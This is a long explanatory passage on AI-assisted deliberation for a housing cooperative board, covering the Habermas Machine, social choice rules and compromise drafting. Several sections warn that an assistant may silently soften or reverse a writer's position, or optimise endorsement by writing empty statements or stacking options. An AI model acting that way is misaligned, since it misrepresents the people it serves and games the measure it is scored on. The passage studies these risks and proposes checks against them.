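Members may come to rely on suggested wordings. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, people sent 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted without editing them. Those whose suggestions took account of others' views sent more messages in total than people without AI, but wrote about four or five fewer themselves. The heaviest users tended to send the most messages. On the board, a member who keeps accepting suggestions could take up more of the discussion while putting less of their own thinking into it.

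Written advice may not fully substitute for AI suggestions. Huq and colleagues found that a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and find common ground did not keep groups as mixed in opinion as the AI suggestions did. But the board isn't trying to keep strangers in the same chat room. It makes sense to ask Ben to rephrase the message himself first, and to offer a version only if he wants one. He then has to think about what he means, and the others hear it in his own words.

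### Checking that a rewording keeps the refusal

Even willing users can end up sending something they do not mean. In a test described in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), GPT-3.5 changed "I find this assumption absurd" to "I respectfully disagree with this assumption." The people judging the revisions preferred the revised version. But an author is more likely to keep an assumption that a reviewer merely disagrees with than one the reviewer finds absurd.

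Some rewordings reverse the writer's position. When Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 reword people's comments, it changed the original opinion in 12 cases (12.7%). One participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and the model wrote in favour of legalising it. Average similarity scores did not reveal the problem. BERTScore, for example, averaged 0.87 out of 1 between the first drafts and the final comments.

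The board needs a check that compares what the two versions claim and demand:

1. A model lists the claims, reasons, demands, refusals and conditions in the original message. It lists accusations separately, along with any facts they allege.
2. In a separate session, the model makes the same list for the rewording without seeing the original. This keeps it from filling gaps with what it already knows.
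3. A third session compares the lists and marks each item as kept, weakened, strengthened, missing or new. An ordinary program checks names, numbers and words such as "not", "never" and "unless".
4. The assistant discards the suggestion if anything other than a personal attack has changed. An allegation that bears on the decision, such as a conflict of interest, has to stay.
5. The writer sees both versions side by side, with the differences marked, and chooses.

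For Ben's message, the comparison would look like this.

| | Ben's draft | Good rewording | Bad rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mrs Hall is a prisoner in her flat | Kept | Weakened to "concerns about accessibility" |
| Judgement | Savings on gas do not justify this | Kept | Missing |
| Demand | Do not choose insulation | Kept | Weakened to weighing both |
| Accusation | Chen would do this to her | Removed | Removed |
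| New material | | None | Thanks to Chen, and a hope of weighing both |

Ben never writes "do not choose insulation", so the model has to infer that demand and may soften it in both lists. A second test is to give only the rewording to someone who hasn't seen the draft and ask whether the writer would accept insulation. If they answer "possibly", the rewording has failed. The board can run this test on old messages before it switches the feature on, and compare the failures across members. If the assistant keeps softening Ben's refusals but leaves Chen's intact, it is weakening the case for the lift.

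## Drafting a statement the group can accept

A common statement is a text meant to express what all or most members can endorse. It represents the whole group, whereas a reworded message represents one member, who can refuse to send it. The easiest way to get everyone to endorse a common statement is to leave out whatever they disagree about.

The best-known system for drafting such statements is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who studied how people reach understanding by exchanging reasons. The researchers call it a "caucus mediator" because it deals with each member privately, and the members never talk to one another.

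### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Opinions. Each member has five minutes to write what they think and why, in 10 to 200 words.
2. Candidates. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. Predicted rankings. A second model estimates from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16 statements.
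4. Simulated election. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. First real vote. Members rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Critiques. Each member writes privately what they would change about it.
7. Revision. The two models go through steps 2 to 4 again, this time with the critiques and the first winner as well as the opinions. Members rank the results.
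8. Final vote. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Under the Schulze method, near-identical drafts don't split the vote. This is useful because a language model asked for 16 statements may write many that barely differ.

Members never see the drafts that lose the simulated election. If the second model misjudges Ben's preferences, it may discard drafts he would have liked before he can vote on them. In their 2026 paper on the system, Tessler and colleagues accept that fairness requires the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone, and that models may do worse with people who write non-standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions. They also acknowledge that the system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary the drafts. If all 16 drafts lean towards the roof, the winning draft will too, even if the election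 is fair.

### Training the two models

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The one that writes statements has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Tessler and colleagues had groups rate its statements, trained it to imitate the ones they rated highly, and repeated this with new participants. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

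The second model, called a personalised reward model, has only 1.4 billion parameters. It reads one member's opinion and one draft, and gives the draft a score, r, for how much that member would agree with it. To train it, the team broke people's real rankings into pairs, each recording that a person preferred one statement to another. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability of a preference:

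P(member prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If drafts A and B have the same score, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. A secondary goal of training was to predict whether people would rate a statement as high quality.

According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. The small reward model also predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that was given instructions but no special training. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and a current model might not need that training.

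The board hardly needs predictions, because an assistant can write four drafts and ask five neighbours to rank them. Predictions help when a system has to screen many drafts before asking people to read any.

### The experiments

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Different groups took part in different comparisons.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
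| AI's statement or a human mediator's | 439 people, 75 groups | Members preferred the AI's 56% of the time and the human's 44% |
| First winner or revised winner | 1,692 people, 349 groups | Members preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without sight of the critiques | 245 people, 50 groups | Members ranked the version that used the critiques higher |
| Reading one another's opinions, with no group statement | 372 people, 75 groups | Members' views did not converge |
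| Citizens' assembly | 200 people | Endorsement and convergence were similar to the other groups |

The third comparison shows that the critiques themselves improved the statements. It rules out another explanation for the second comparison's result, which is that people prefer whichever statement they see last and have put some effort into.

### Who the human mediators were

The abstract of the *Science* paper gives the figure of 5,734 alongside the preference for AI statements, but only 439 people took part in that comparison. The researchers picked one person at random from each group of six to be the mediator, and gave them some training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Tessler and colleagues describe these mediators as "nonprofessional".

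The mediators also had no critique round, so the comparison shows only that a trained model writes a somewhat more popular paragraph than a briefly trained amateur does. A professional mediator would talk to Ben and find out what he could accept, and the experiment didn't compare the model with a mediator of that kind.

The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 outsiders found them clearer, more informative, less like one writer's personal opinion and better at capturing the majority's view. But the panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which are the two things a mediator should care about most.

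The machine has a clearer advantage in speed, since it took seconds and people took minutes. It could also process far more opinions than a person can, though the experiments included at most five at a time.

### Why people's views converged

Before and after the discussions, participants said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. When groups used the machine, the average score rose by about 8 points, roughly the effect of one person joining the majority in one discussion out of five. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

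The groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that mediation works, but it should also worry anyone who wants an assistant that doesn't steer. Both sets of groups had access to their members' reasons, but people changed their views only when an AI had turned those reasons into a joint statement. One innocent explanation is that a good synthesis makes the reasons easier to understand. The groups with the AI also wrote critiques, so they may have thought harder. However, views converged to a similar degree without any critiques when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be the joint statement itself, whoever writes it.

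The majority gained more than the minority did. It grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### How much weight the minority got

To check whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers turned each text into numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" and placed every opinion and group statement on it. They then estimated how far the minority's opinions had shifted the statement towards the minority's end of the line.

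Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the first draft suited the majority and so most complaints came from the minority.

This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore dissenters, but a position on a line shows only which side a text favours. A draft for the board could favour the lift by calling accessibility "vital" and still leave out the fact that Mrs Hall cannot get downstairs, and the measure wouldn't detect the omission.

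### The citizens' assembly

The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited an assembly of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The members met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear.

On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found a weak link that could easily be due to chance, but this doesn't prove that the statements had no influence.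 The analysis was exploratory, and no groups in the assembly discussed the same questions without the machine.

### Since 2024

No independent team seems to have replicated the comparison with human mediators. When Palomo Hernández examined the system in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), it was not available to the public and only its designers had tested it. DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' ratings, so other teams could build their own version.

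Later projects test something different. Low and colleagues describe Habermolt, where AI agents write the opinions, so an endorsement may not reflect much thought by the user. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator, but the dispute is between a buyer and a seller, and an AI always plays the buyer. The human mediators earned no bonus if the two sides walked away, the kind of incentive the *Model Standards* discourage.

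Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome had political consequences, or whether trust in the system would survive a real political fight. They also assume that people state their opinions sincerely, but somebody with £60,000 at stake might not.

### Is agreement the aim?

The main objection to the Habermas Machine is that it treats agreement as the purpose of discussion. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani, Volpe denies that Habermas wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus.

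Palomo Hernández similarly reads Habermas as saying that people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. On this reading, they may well fail to agree, but the discussion can still be worthwhile. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and thought that any result should stay open to challenge.

Habermas objected to the machine in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for publicity. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

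Palomo Hernández also argues that the design contains political choices which its makers present as neutral:

- The researchers had an AI generate the questions and then removed any that might provoke offensive comments, so participants had no say in the agenda.
- Participants write and vote alone. If they change their minds, they do so because of a machine's text, not because another person answered their argument.
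- The process has no way to end with the finding that two positions are irreconcilable.
- The system treats fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction.

Some of these points are stronger than others. The first concerns the experiments, and Palomo Hernández grants that a group could choose its own questions. The second is a fair criticism of the machine, but it would not apply to a board that asks for a draft after arguing for a week. The last relies on a 2022 predecessor that added up predicted levels of agreement. The 2024 system combines rankings instead, partly because nobody can reliably compare how strongly two people feel.

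The most serious problem for the board is that the machine's procedure can't end without choosing a statement. A ranking always has a winner, even if all five members dislike every draft. Participants also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement, so low ratings would reveal a failure to agree, but nothing in the procedure acts on them.

### The researchers' answer

Tessler and colleagues respond to such objections in their 2026 paper. They use "common ground" to mean things people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A group statement can therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which can set the agenda for a vote or negotiation. The researchers add that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, and that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

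They defend private participation because people may be more candid when nobody is watching. But they concede that it does little to build trust or empathy, without which a policy may be harder to carry out.

This is a good account of what such a system should do, but it isn't evidence that the Habermas Machine does it. The reward model was trained to predict which statements people rank highly. Nobody has reported testing whether it ranks an accurate "we disagree about Y" above a smoother draft.

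The experiments show that people in short discussions with nothing at stake endorse the machine's drafts, and that participants' critiques improve the drafts. The critics have shown that Habermas's theory gives little support for building a system around agreement, but not that the machine produces false agreement, because Palomo Hernández worked from published descriptions and did not test it. Habermas's approval matters less to the board than whether Ben can sign a statement without giving up more than he realises.

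### Why vague statements win

Every specific claim in a draft could lead someone to reject it. Suppose each of five members has a 90% chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others. The chance that all five accept the whole draft is 59% if it makes one claim, but only 21% if it makes three. A system that selects drafts for endorsement will therefore tend to choose ones that say less, even if nobody designed it to.

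People also endorse vague wording because they can read their own view into it. If a draft includes a promise to "put urgent work first", Ana will think of the roof and Ben of the lift.

Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They say this did not happen in their small groups, and outside raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones. But an informative statement can still avoid committing anyone to anything. For example, a paragraph could list the leak, the lift and the heating bills without bringing the group closer to a choice.

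One proposal for larger groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every level. The risk is that if one person at each table holds the same dissenting view, every table's statement could omit it, and the later statements would then leave out a view shared by a hundred people.

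Vague wording is sometimes useful, for example when a board wants to record a shared goal and decide on the means later. It is harmful when members wrongly think they have decided something, or when somebody later uses the text to claim a mandate for the roof.

### An empty statement and a committed one

Suppose the board wants a common statement on Saturday, before Sunday's vote. Drafting one is a new job for the assistant, so all five members have to approve it first. The assistant could write this:

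> We all want a safe, warm and accessible building. The board will put the most urgent work first and take every household's needs into account.

All five members could sign it within a minute. Here is a statement that commits the board to something:

> The board will not fit insulation while the roof leaks, because the insulation would get wet and stop working. The board recognises that Mrs Hall is stuck whenever the lift fails. It has not agreed whether to pay for the roof or the lift first, and will vote on Sunday.

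A simple test separates the two: does the text rule out any option that a member still wants?

| Option | Who wants it | Empty statement | Committed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation, with the roof left as it is | Chen | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Lift | Ben | Allows it | Allows it |
| Roof | Ana, Dita, Emre | Allows it | Allows it |

The assistant should fill in the "Who wants it" column from the poll it ran before drafting. Otherwise, if Chen reads the draft and gives up on insulation, the draft could fail the test because nobody wants insulation any more, even though it has worked. The test includes the words "a member still wants" so that a draft can't pass by ruling out something nobody asked for, such as a swimming pool.

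Someone who hasn't read the chat, or a model in a separate session, fills in the last two columns using only the statement and the list of options. For each option, they say whether the board could choose it without going against the statement. The members should then answer the same question, with their answers hidden until everyone has replied. If Ana thinks the text rules out the lift and Ben thinks it doesn't, they have endorsed the same words with different meanings in mind.

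A statement that passes the test has content, but it may not be fair. Here only Chen gives something up. The draft isn't unreasonable, because Chen said on Friday that the roof or the lift would be acceptable. But an assistant rewarded for passing the test could learn to write drafts that override whoever is alone in their view. Members should therefore approve or reject the text in a hidden vote, and the board should not call it a common statement of all five unless Chen approves it.

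Revising a draft in response to critiques can make it vague again. Chen might ask what will happen to insulation once the roof is sound. A revision that promises to "revisit insulation in due course" acknowledges the complaint but commits the board to nothing. If Chen asks for a quote by March, the revision should commit the board to getting one by then, and the others can decide whether they accept that.

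A text that fails the test can still be useful. A list of facts that all five members accept rules nothing out, but it can save them from arguing about the surveyor's report again. The assistant should label such a text as shared facts or aims so that nobody mistakes it for a decision.

### Reporting that there is no common ground

The simplest way to let the procedure end without a statement is to add "no common statement" to every ballot. Members rank it along with the drafts, and if it wins, the assistant stops drafting. A majority could still outvote a single objector, so a second rule is necessary. If anyone answers "could not accept", the assistant may name the members who accepted the text and report it as their view, but not as the board's.

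The assistant should also stop revising when members can agree only on drafts with no substance, or when they keep disagreeing about what a draft rules out, because more rewording would only make the disagreement harder to see.

The board should set the limit in advance, for example two rounds of critiques and a deadline of Saturday at nine, because the timing can favour one side. Further drafting delays the vote, which hurts Ana if the leak is getting worse. Giving up early helps the roof proposal, which already has a majority.

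Once drafting stops, the assistant can describe the disagreement instead. Low and colleagues point to two existing approaches for large groups. Pol.is, an online platform, lets people vote on one another's statements and groups those who vote alike, which shows where the divisions are. Another method selects several statements that represent opinions in proportion to their support, so that a large enough minority gets its own. Five people can find their factions without software, but they could still use the second idea by giving Ben his own paragraph rather than a clause in someone else's.

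Zaghouani proposes that any draft expressing some agreement must also include at least one criticism from a minority and a "tension" line listing the conflicts the draft leaves unresolved. The last sentence of the committed statement is such a line.

If Chen rejects that statement, the assistant might report:

> The board has not agreed how to spend the £60,000. All five members accept that water is coming into two flats and that Mrs Hall is stuck whenever the lift fails. Ana, Dita and Emre would replace the roof, Ben would replace the lift, and Chen would insulate first. The members disagree about which problem is more urgent, and Chen does not accept that insulation has to wait for the roof. The vote is on Sunday.

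The report may include the sentence about what all five accept only if all five have confirmed it. It also shows that Chen and Ana disagree about whether insulation can go in before the roof, which a smoother draft would have hidden. A surveyor could settle that question before anyone votes.

This report should count as a success if the members confirm that it describes their disagreement correctly, even though a developer who scores the assistant by how often groups agree would count it as a failure. The board can still decide on Sunday, because a majority vote doesn't require Ben or Chen to say they agree.

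## Choosing between possible compromises

Members who can't agree on a statement may still reach a compromise. A common statement collects what people already accept, whereas in a compromise each side gives something up. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* with a household choosing between chicken, beef and lamb for dinner. Everyone wants meat, but that consensus doesn't settle which meat to cook. A compromise would be to eat the chicken tonight, because it is already in the fridge, and have beef and lamb another time.

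A compromise has to leave each side better off than no agreement, so which compromises are possible depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the board then votes by majority, it will probably choose the roof, so Ana, Dita and Emre have little to gain from a deal and Ben has little to bargain with. The packages below instead assume that the cooperative's rules require all five members to approve spending on this scale. Without a deal, the money would stay in the bank and the roof would keep leaking, so everyone would have a reason to negotiate.

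### Finding packages worth considering

Ben's position is that the board should buy a new lift. His interest, the reason he wants it, is that Mrs Hall should be able to leave her flat. If the assistant asks what a new lift would change for her, members may think of cheaper ways to help, such as a maintenance contract that guarantees repairs within a day.

People often have good reason to hide their interests. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch. She hides the deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely ask for a quick transfer.

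Yang and Nyarko tested an AI that steps in at that point. They had 344 people in the US negotiate the sale of a web address in pairs. In one condition, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in this condition rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among people without this help. The AI did not change the price in 73 of the 75 proposals, and it added terms the pairs had rarely considered, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

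The other pairs had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, or from hearing that a proposal is good for both sides. The instructions also told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonus, whereas five neighbours sharing one fund are competing, at least in part. The board could still borrow the idea after any decision. The assistant would ask each member what addition would help, and the addition would take effect only if all five accepted it. This would require an exception to the board's rule against private messages about the options.

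Packages can also come from trading across issues, where each side gives way on what matters less to it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* tested this in a quarrel over a basketball shirt, in which the two sides could trade a refund, two bad reviews and apologies. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for novice human mediators. Its suggestions also tended to be concrete. In one message, it offered a choice between an apology with store credit and a return for a full refund, while one human mediator only told the parties that "something else will have to be given up".

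The AI's many suggestions did not clearly lead to more deals. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. When the two sides had very different priorities, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

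A conditional offer makes it safer to give way. Ben might say he will accept the roof if the lift is funded next. If the others refuse, his concession lapses, so the assistant must not count him as a supporter of the roof.

Members can also take turns, as the household did with dinner. If the cooperative saves £20,000 a year, the £5,000 left after the roof would grow to £65,000 in three years, enough for the lift at today's price. But Ben would have only a promise after Ana got her roof, so the deal should give a date and an amount, and say what happens if the board misses them.

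### Three packages, three winners

Suppose the board now has three packages. Each member scores them from 0 to 10, where 0 means no better than having no agreement.

| Package | Ana | Dita | Emre | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. New roof | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B. Roof repair (£20,000), lift overhaul (£15,000), insulation for part of the building (£15,000), £10,000 in reserve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
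| C. New roof, with future savings promised to the lift and then to insulation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Three common rules for choosing between them give three different answers.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 34 | 30 | 33 | A |
| Highest score for the worst-off member | 2 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Highest product of the scores | 4,000 | 7,776 | 10,240 | C |

Choosing the compromise with the highest total counts a point equally whoever receives it. Moving from C to A gives Ana, Dita and Emre two more points each and takes three from Ben and two from Chen, for a net gain of one. If Ana, Dita and Emre usually agree with one another, this rule could repeatedly leave Ben and Chen with very little.

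The worst-off rule protects the member with the lowest score, but it doesn't count the other members' scores. Under this rule, B would beat a package that scored 10 for four members and 5 for the fifth.

Economists call the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. It responds to proportional changes, so doubling one member's score makes up for halving another's. Moving from A to C lowers three members' scores by a fifth, but it doubles Chen's and multiplies Ben's by two and a half. A package that leaves anybody at 0 has a product of 0, so it ranks below any package that gives everyone something.

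Developers can also build these rules into how a model writes a group statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats each word fragment the model adds as a small collective decision, and applies the product rule or the worst-off rule as the text grows. To compare three packages, the board only needs a spreadsheet, which members can check.

### Comparing scores between people

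Nobody knows whether Ana's 10 means as much as Ben's. Suppose Ana marks more harshly and halves the scores she gave above, to 5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Her preferences haven't changed, but A and C now tie with a total of 29, and C replaces B as the choice under the worst-off rule. C still has the highest product, because halving all of Ana's scores halves all three products.

The product depends instead on what counts as 0. If Chen insists that having no agreement is worth 3 points, Chen's gains fall to 3 for B and 1 for C, and A becomes worse for Chen than no agreement. B then wins with a product of 3,888, against 2,560 for C. A member can therefore change the result by exaggerating how little they need a deal.

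*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a common measure of how good an option is for each of two people, using only their rankings. An option's score for a person is the share of all possible options, including itself, that are no better for that person. The method chooses the option whose lower score is highest. On the board, Ana, Dita and Emre rank the packages A, C, B, while Ben and Chen rank them B, C, A. The method selects C, which scores two thirds for everyone because it is everyone's second choice. A and B each score only one third for the members who rank them last.

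Rankings can also give minorities a limited veto. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) criticises the voting method in the Habermas Machine because it can override a large minority to please a slight majority. On the board, it would choose A, which three of five members prefer to everything else. The paper recommends an older idea, the proportional veto core. Under this rule, a group that makes up 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. For a group of any size, the threshold is 100% minus the group's share of the voters.

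Ben and Chen are 40% of the board, so they can block a package if they both prefer more than 60% of the packages to it. They both prefer B and C to A, and those are 67% of the packages, so they can block A. Ana, Dita and Emre are 60% of the board, so they need to prefer more than 40% of the packages. They all prefer A and C to B, so they can block B, which leaves C as the only package that no group can block.

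Both methods depend on which options are on the list, so an assistant can change the outcome by adding options that nobody needed. Suppose it adds two slightly worse versions of A, with different roof tiles, which Ana, Dita and Emre still prefer to C. Ben and Chen now prefer only two of the five packages (40%) to A, so they lose their veto. Ana, Dita and Emre prefer three of the five to C, so they can block C. A now wins, including on the shared yardstick.

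Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the options matters, and say that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. For the board, this means merging near-duplicate options before anyone ranks the list, and letting every member object to any option on it.

If the board chooses no rule, the model may apply one of its own. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods between people, using problems from an earlier study with human participants. The models maximised total benefit unless the researchers told them to be fair. Even then, they rarely made the outcome as equal as possible, which people often did. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from a menu of divisions instead of devising their own, they consistently favoured equality. Newer models may behave differently. The board can avoid relying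 on the model's choice of rule by having the model write the packages and an ordinary program apply the board's rule.

### Representing a large group in proportion

Five people can check a list of options themselves, but in a cooperative with hundreds of households, someone has to decide which proposals to put on the list. Generative social choice is a family of methods for making that choice. A language model writes statements and predicts how much each person would approve of them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to select a set of statements.

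*Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes one procedure. Suppose 100 households are to have five statements, so that each statement represents 20 of them.

1. The model looks for a group of 20 households and a statement that suits them, choosing the pair so that the least satisfied household in the group is as satisfied as possible.
2. The program adds the statement to the set and removes those 20 households from the pool.
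3. It repeats this with the remaining households until there are five statements.

If the model answers perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means the program can assign each household to one statement, with about the same number of households per statement, so that no group large enough to deserve a statement is neglected. A group is neglected if all its members would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but they all rate their assigned statements below it.

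A "balanced" summary reflects how many people hold each opinion. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A summary with one sentence for each side represents everybody, but it makes the group look evenly split. In a version of the method that limits the number of words, the majority opinion would get nine tenths of the space.

That version comes from Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), whose paper has the same main title. They also worked out how much the model's errors weaken the guarantee. If its only errors are predictions of people's ratings that are off by up to one level, the guarantee only rules out neglect of more than two levels. No procedure that relies on such predictions can give a stronger guarantee. If the model's statements attract only half as many supporters as the best possible ones would, a group has to be twice as large for the guarantee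 to cover it.

Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE on this basis, using GPT-4o, and tried it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' ideas for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with several alternatives, including a single prompt that gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and asked for a proportional summary.

| | PROSE | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green: average approval, from 1 to 6 | 3.54 | 3.06 |
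| Bowling Green: test statements that revealed a neglected group | 5% | 13% |
| Birth control reviews, balanced sample: average approval | 3.42 | 2.76 |
| Birth control reviews, balanced sample: test statements that revealed a neglected group | 19% | 65% |

No residents or patients rated these summaries. Instead, GPT-4o estimated how much they would approve, using a separate, more elaborate prompt. Its estimates agreed only weakly with the predictions PROSE had used to choose the statements, so at least one of the two sets must be quite inaccurate. The size of the errors in the guarantee is therefore unknown for any real group.

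Generative social choice still has the advantage of an explicit rule. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes it as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation, and notes that explicit rules are easier to interpret than a bare prompt. But a representative set can contain statements that contradict each other. A board can use the set to decide which proposals to consider, but must then choose between them in some other way.

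### Drafting between two viewpoints

Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus draft compromises, using 2,400 pairs of contrasting views about places such as parks and neighbourhoods. In each pair, one person felt safe or welcome and the other didn't. A smaller model scored how closely each draft matched the feelings expressed in each view, and Claude then revised its drafts based on the scores. The researchers call a draft "empathically neutral" when its two scores are about the same.

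Fifty people each took on one of the viewpoints and rated how acceptable the compromises were. For each pair of views, they saw four drafts: two revised using the scores, one produced by step-by-step reasoning alone, and one from a simple prompt. One of the two revised drafts was the favourite in 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if all four had been equally good. The step-by-step draft won 18% of the time and the simple one 5%. Drafts from simple prompts often dealt with only one side's complaint. For example, when one person liked a park's openness and another objected to dogs off the lead, all four simple drafts were about dogs.

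The result is encouraging for drafting, but the raters were role-playing and had no stake in the outcome. Many of the views were also compatible. A park can have both the streetlights one person wants and the cameras another wants, whereas the board can't buy both a roof and a lift. The neutrality score measures only the difference between the two sides, so a draft that ignores both equally would get a perfect score. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet try to increase empathy with each view, and that models may overlook differences in power. They recommend treating the drafts as suggestions for discussion.

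In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) build agreement by merging groups, two at a time. Each person starts with an ideal text. An AI mediator picks two groups and proposes a text between their positions, closer to the larger group's. In the simplest version, members are willing to join the new group if they prefer its text to the status quo. The process ends when one group contains a majority.

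In simulations with sentences about global warming, reaching a majority took an average of 4.8 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences each time and a program chose the one nearest the weighted midpoint. It took 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one sentence, and 41.8 when it wrote a random one. The simulated members judged each text by how far its meaning was from their ideal, so the study shows that aiming for the middle is quick, but not that people would accept the result. The simulations used a weighted average, whereas the paper's general formula minimises the weighted sum of distances, which would select the larger group's own text. Because the process stops at a majority, up to half the members may have no part in the compromise.

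### When the middle is the wrong place

A midpoint may be of no use to anyone. If three board members would spend £55,000 on the roof and two would spend nothing, the weighted average is £33,000, which is more than the repair would cost and far too little for a new roof.

Splitting the difference also rewards extreme demands. Suppose Emre wants £10,000 in reserve and Dita is happy with none, so the midpoint is £5,000. If Emre had opened by asking for £20,000, the midpoint would have been £10,000, which is what he wanted. Members who notice this will open with more extreme demands next time.

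Echenique and Núñez designed a procedure for two sides that removes this incentive. One side offers a set of outcomes. The other either picks one of them or replies with its own set, at least as large, from which the first side must choose. A narrow opening offer allows an equally narrow reply, so it is safer to start generously. They prove that if both sides play well and the options form a continuous range, the result is the compromise their yardstick selects. Five neighbours are unlikely to play it perfectly, but the board can get some of the benefit by asking for the reason behind each number. If Emre has to base his reserve on last year's unpaid charges, he will find it harder to inflate.

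On questions of fact, being in the middle doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If the surveyor says the roof will last two winters and Chen says ten, six is nobody's estimate, and the board should get a second survey. Package B has a similar weakness. If the £20,000 repair doesn't stop the leak, the new insulation will get wet, and the package will be worth much less than the 6 points everyone gave it.

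Rights are another limit. Mrs Hall isn't on the board, so under all three scoring rules her interests count only through the members' scores. If the cooperative has a legal duty to keep her home accessible, Ben shouldn't have to trade something for it. The board should check for such duties and remove any package that breaches them before members start scoring.

Compromise can still be a good idea. There is no correct size for a reserve, and if Emre and Dita have both been honest about what they want, £5,000 may be a good answer.

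### Putting packages to the board

The board should agree on the rule before it sees the packages. Otherwise Ana would favour the total and Ben the worst-off rule. The product is a reasonable default for a board that wants a deal everyone gains from, as long as members can say honestly what having no agreement is worth to them. A board that doesn't trust numerical scores can use rankings and the proportional veto.

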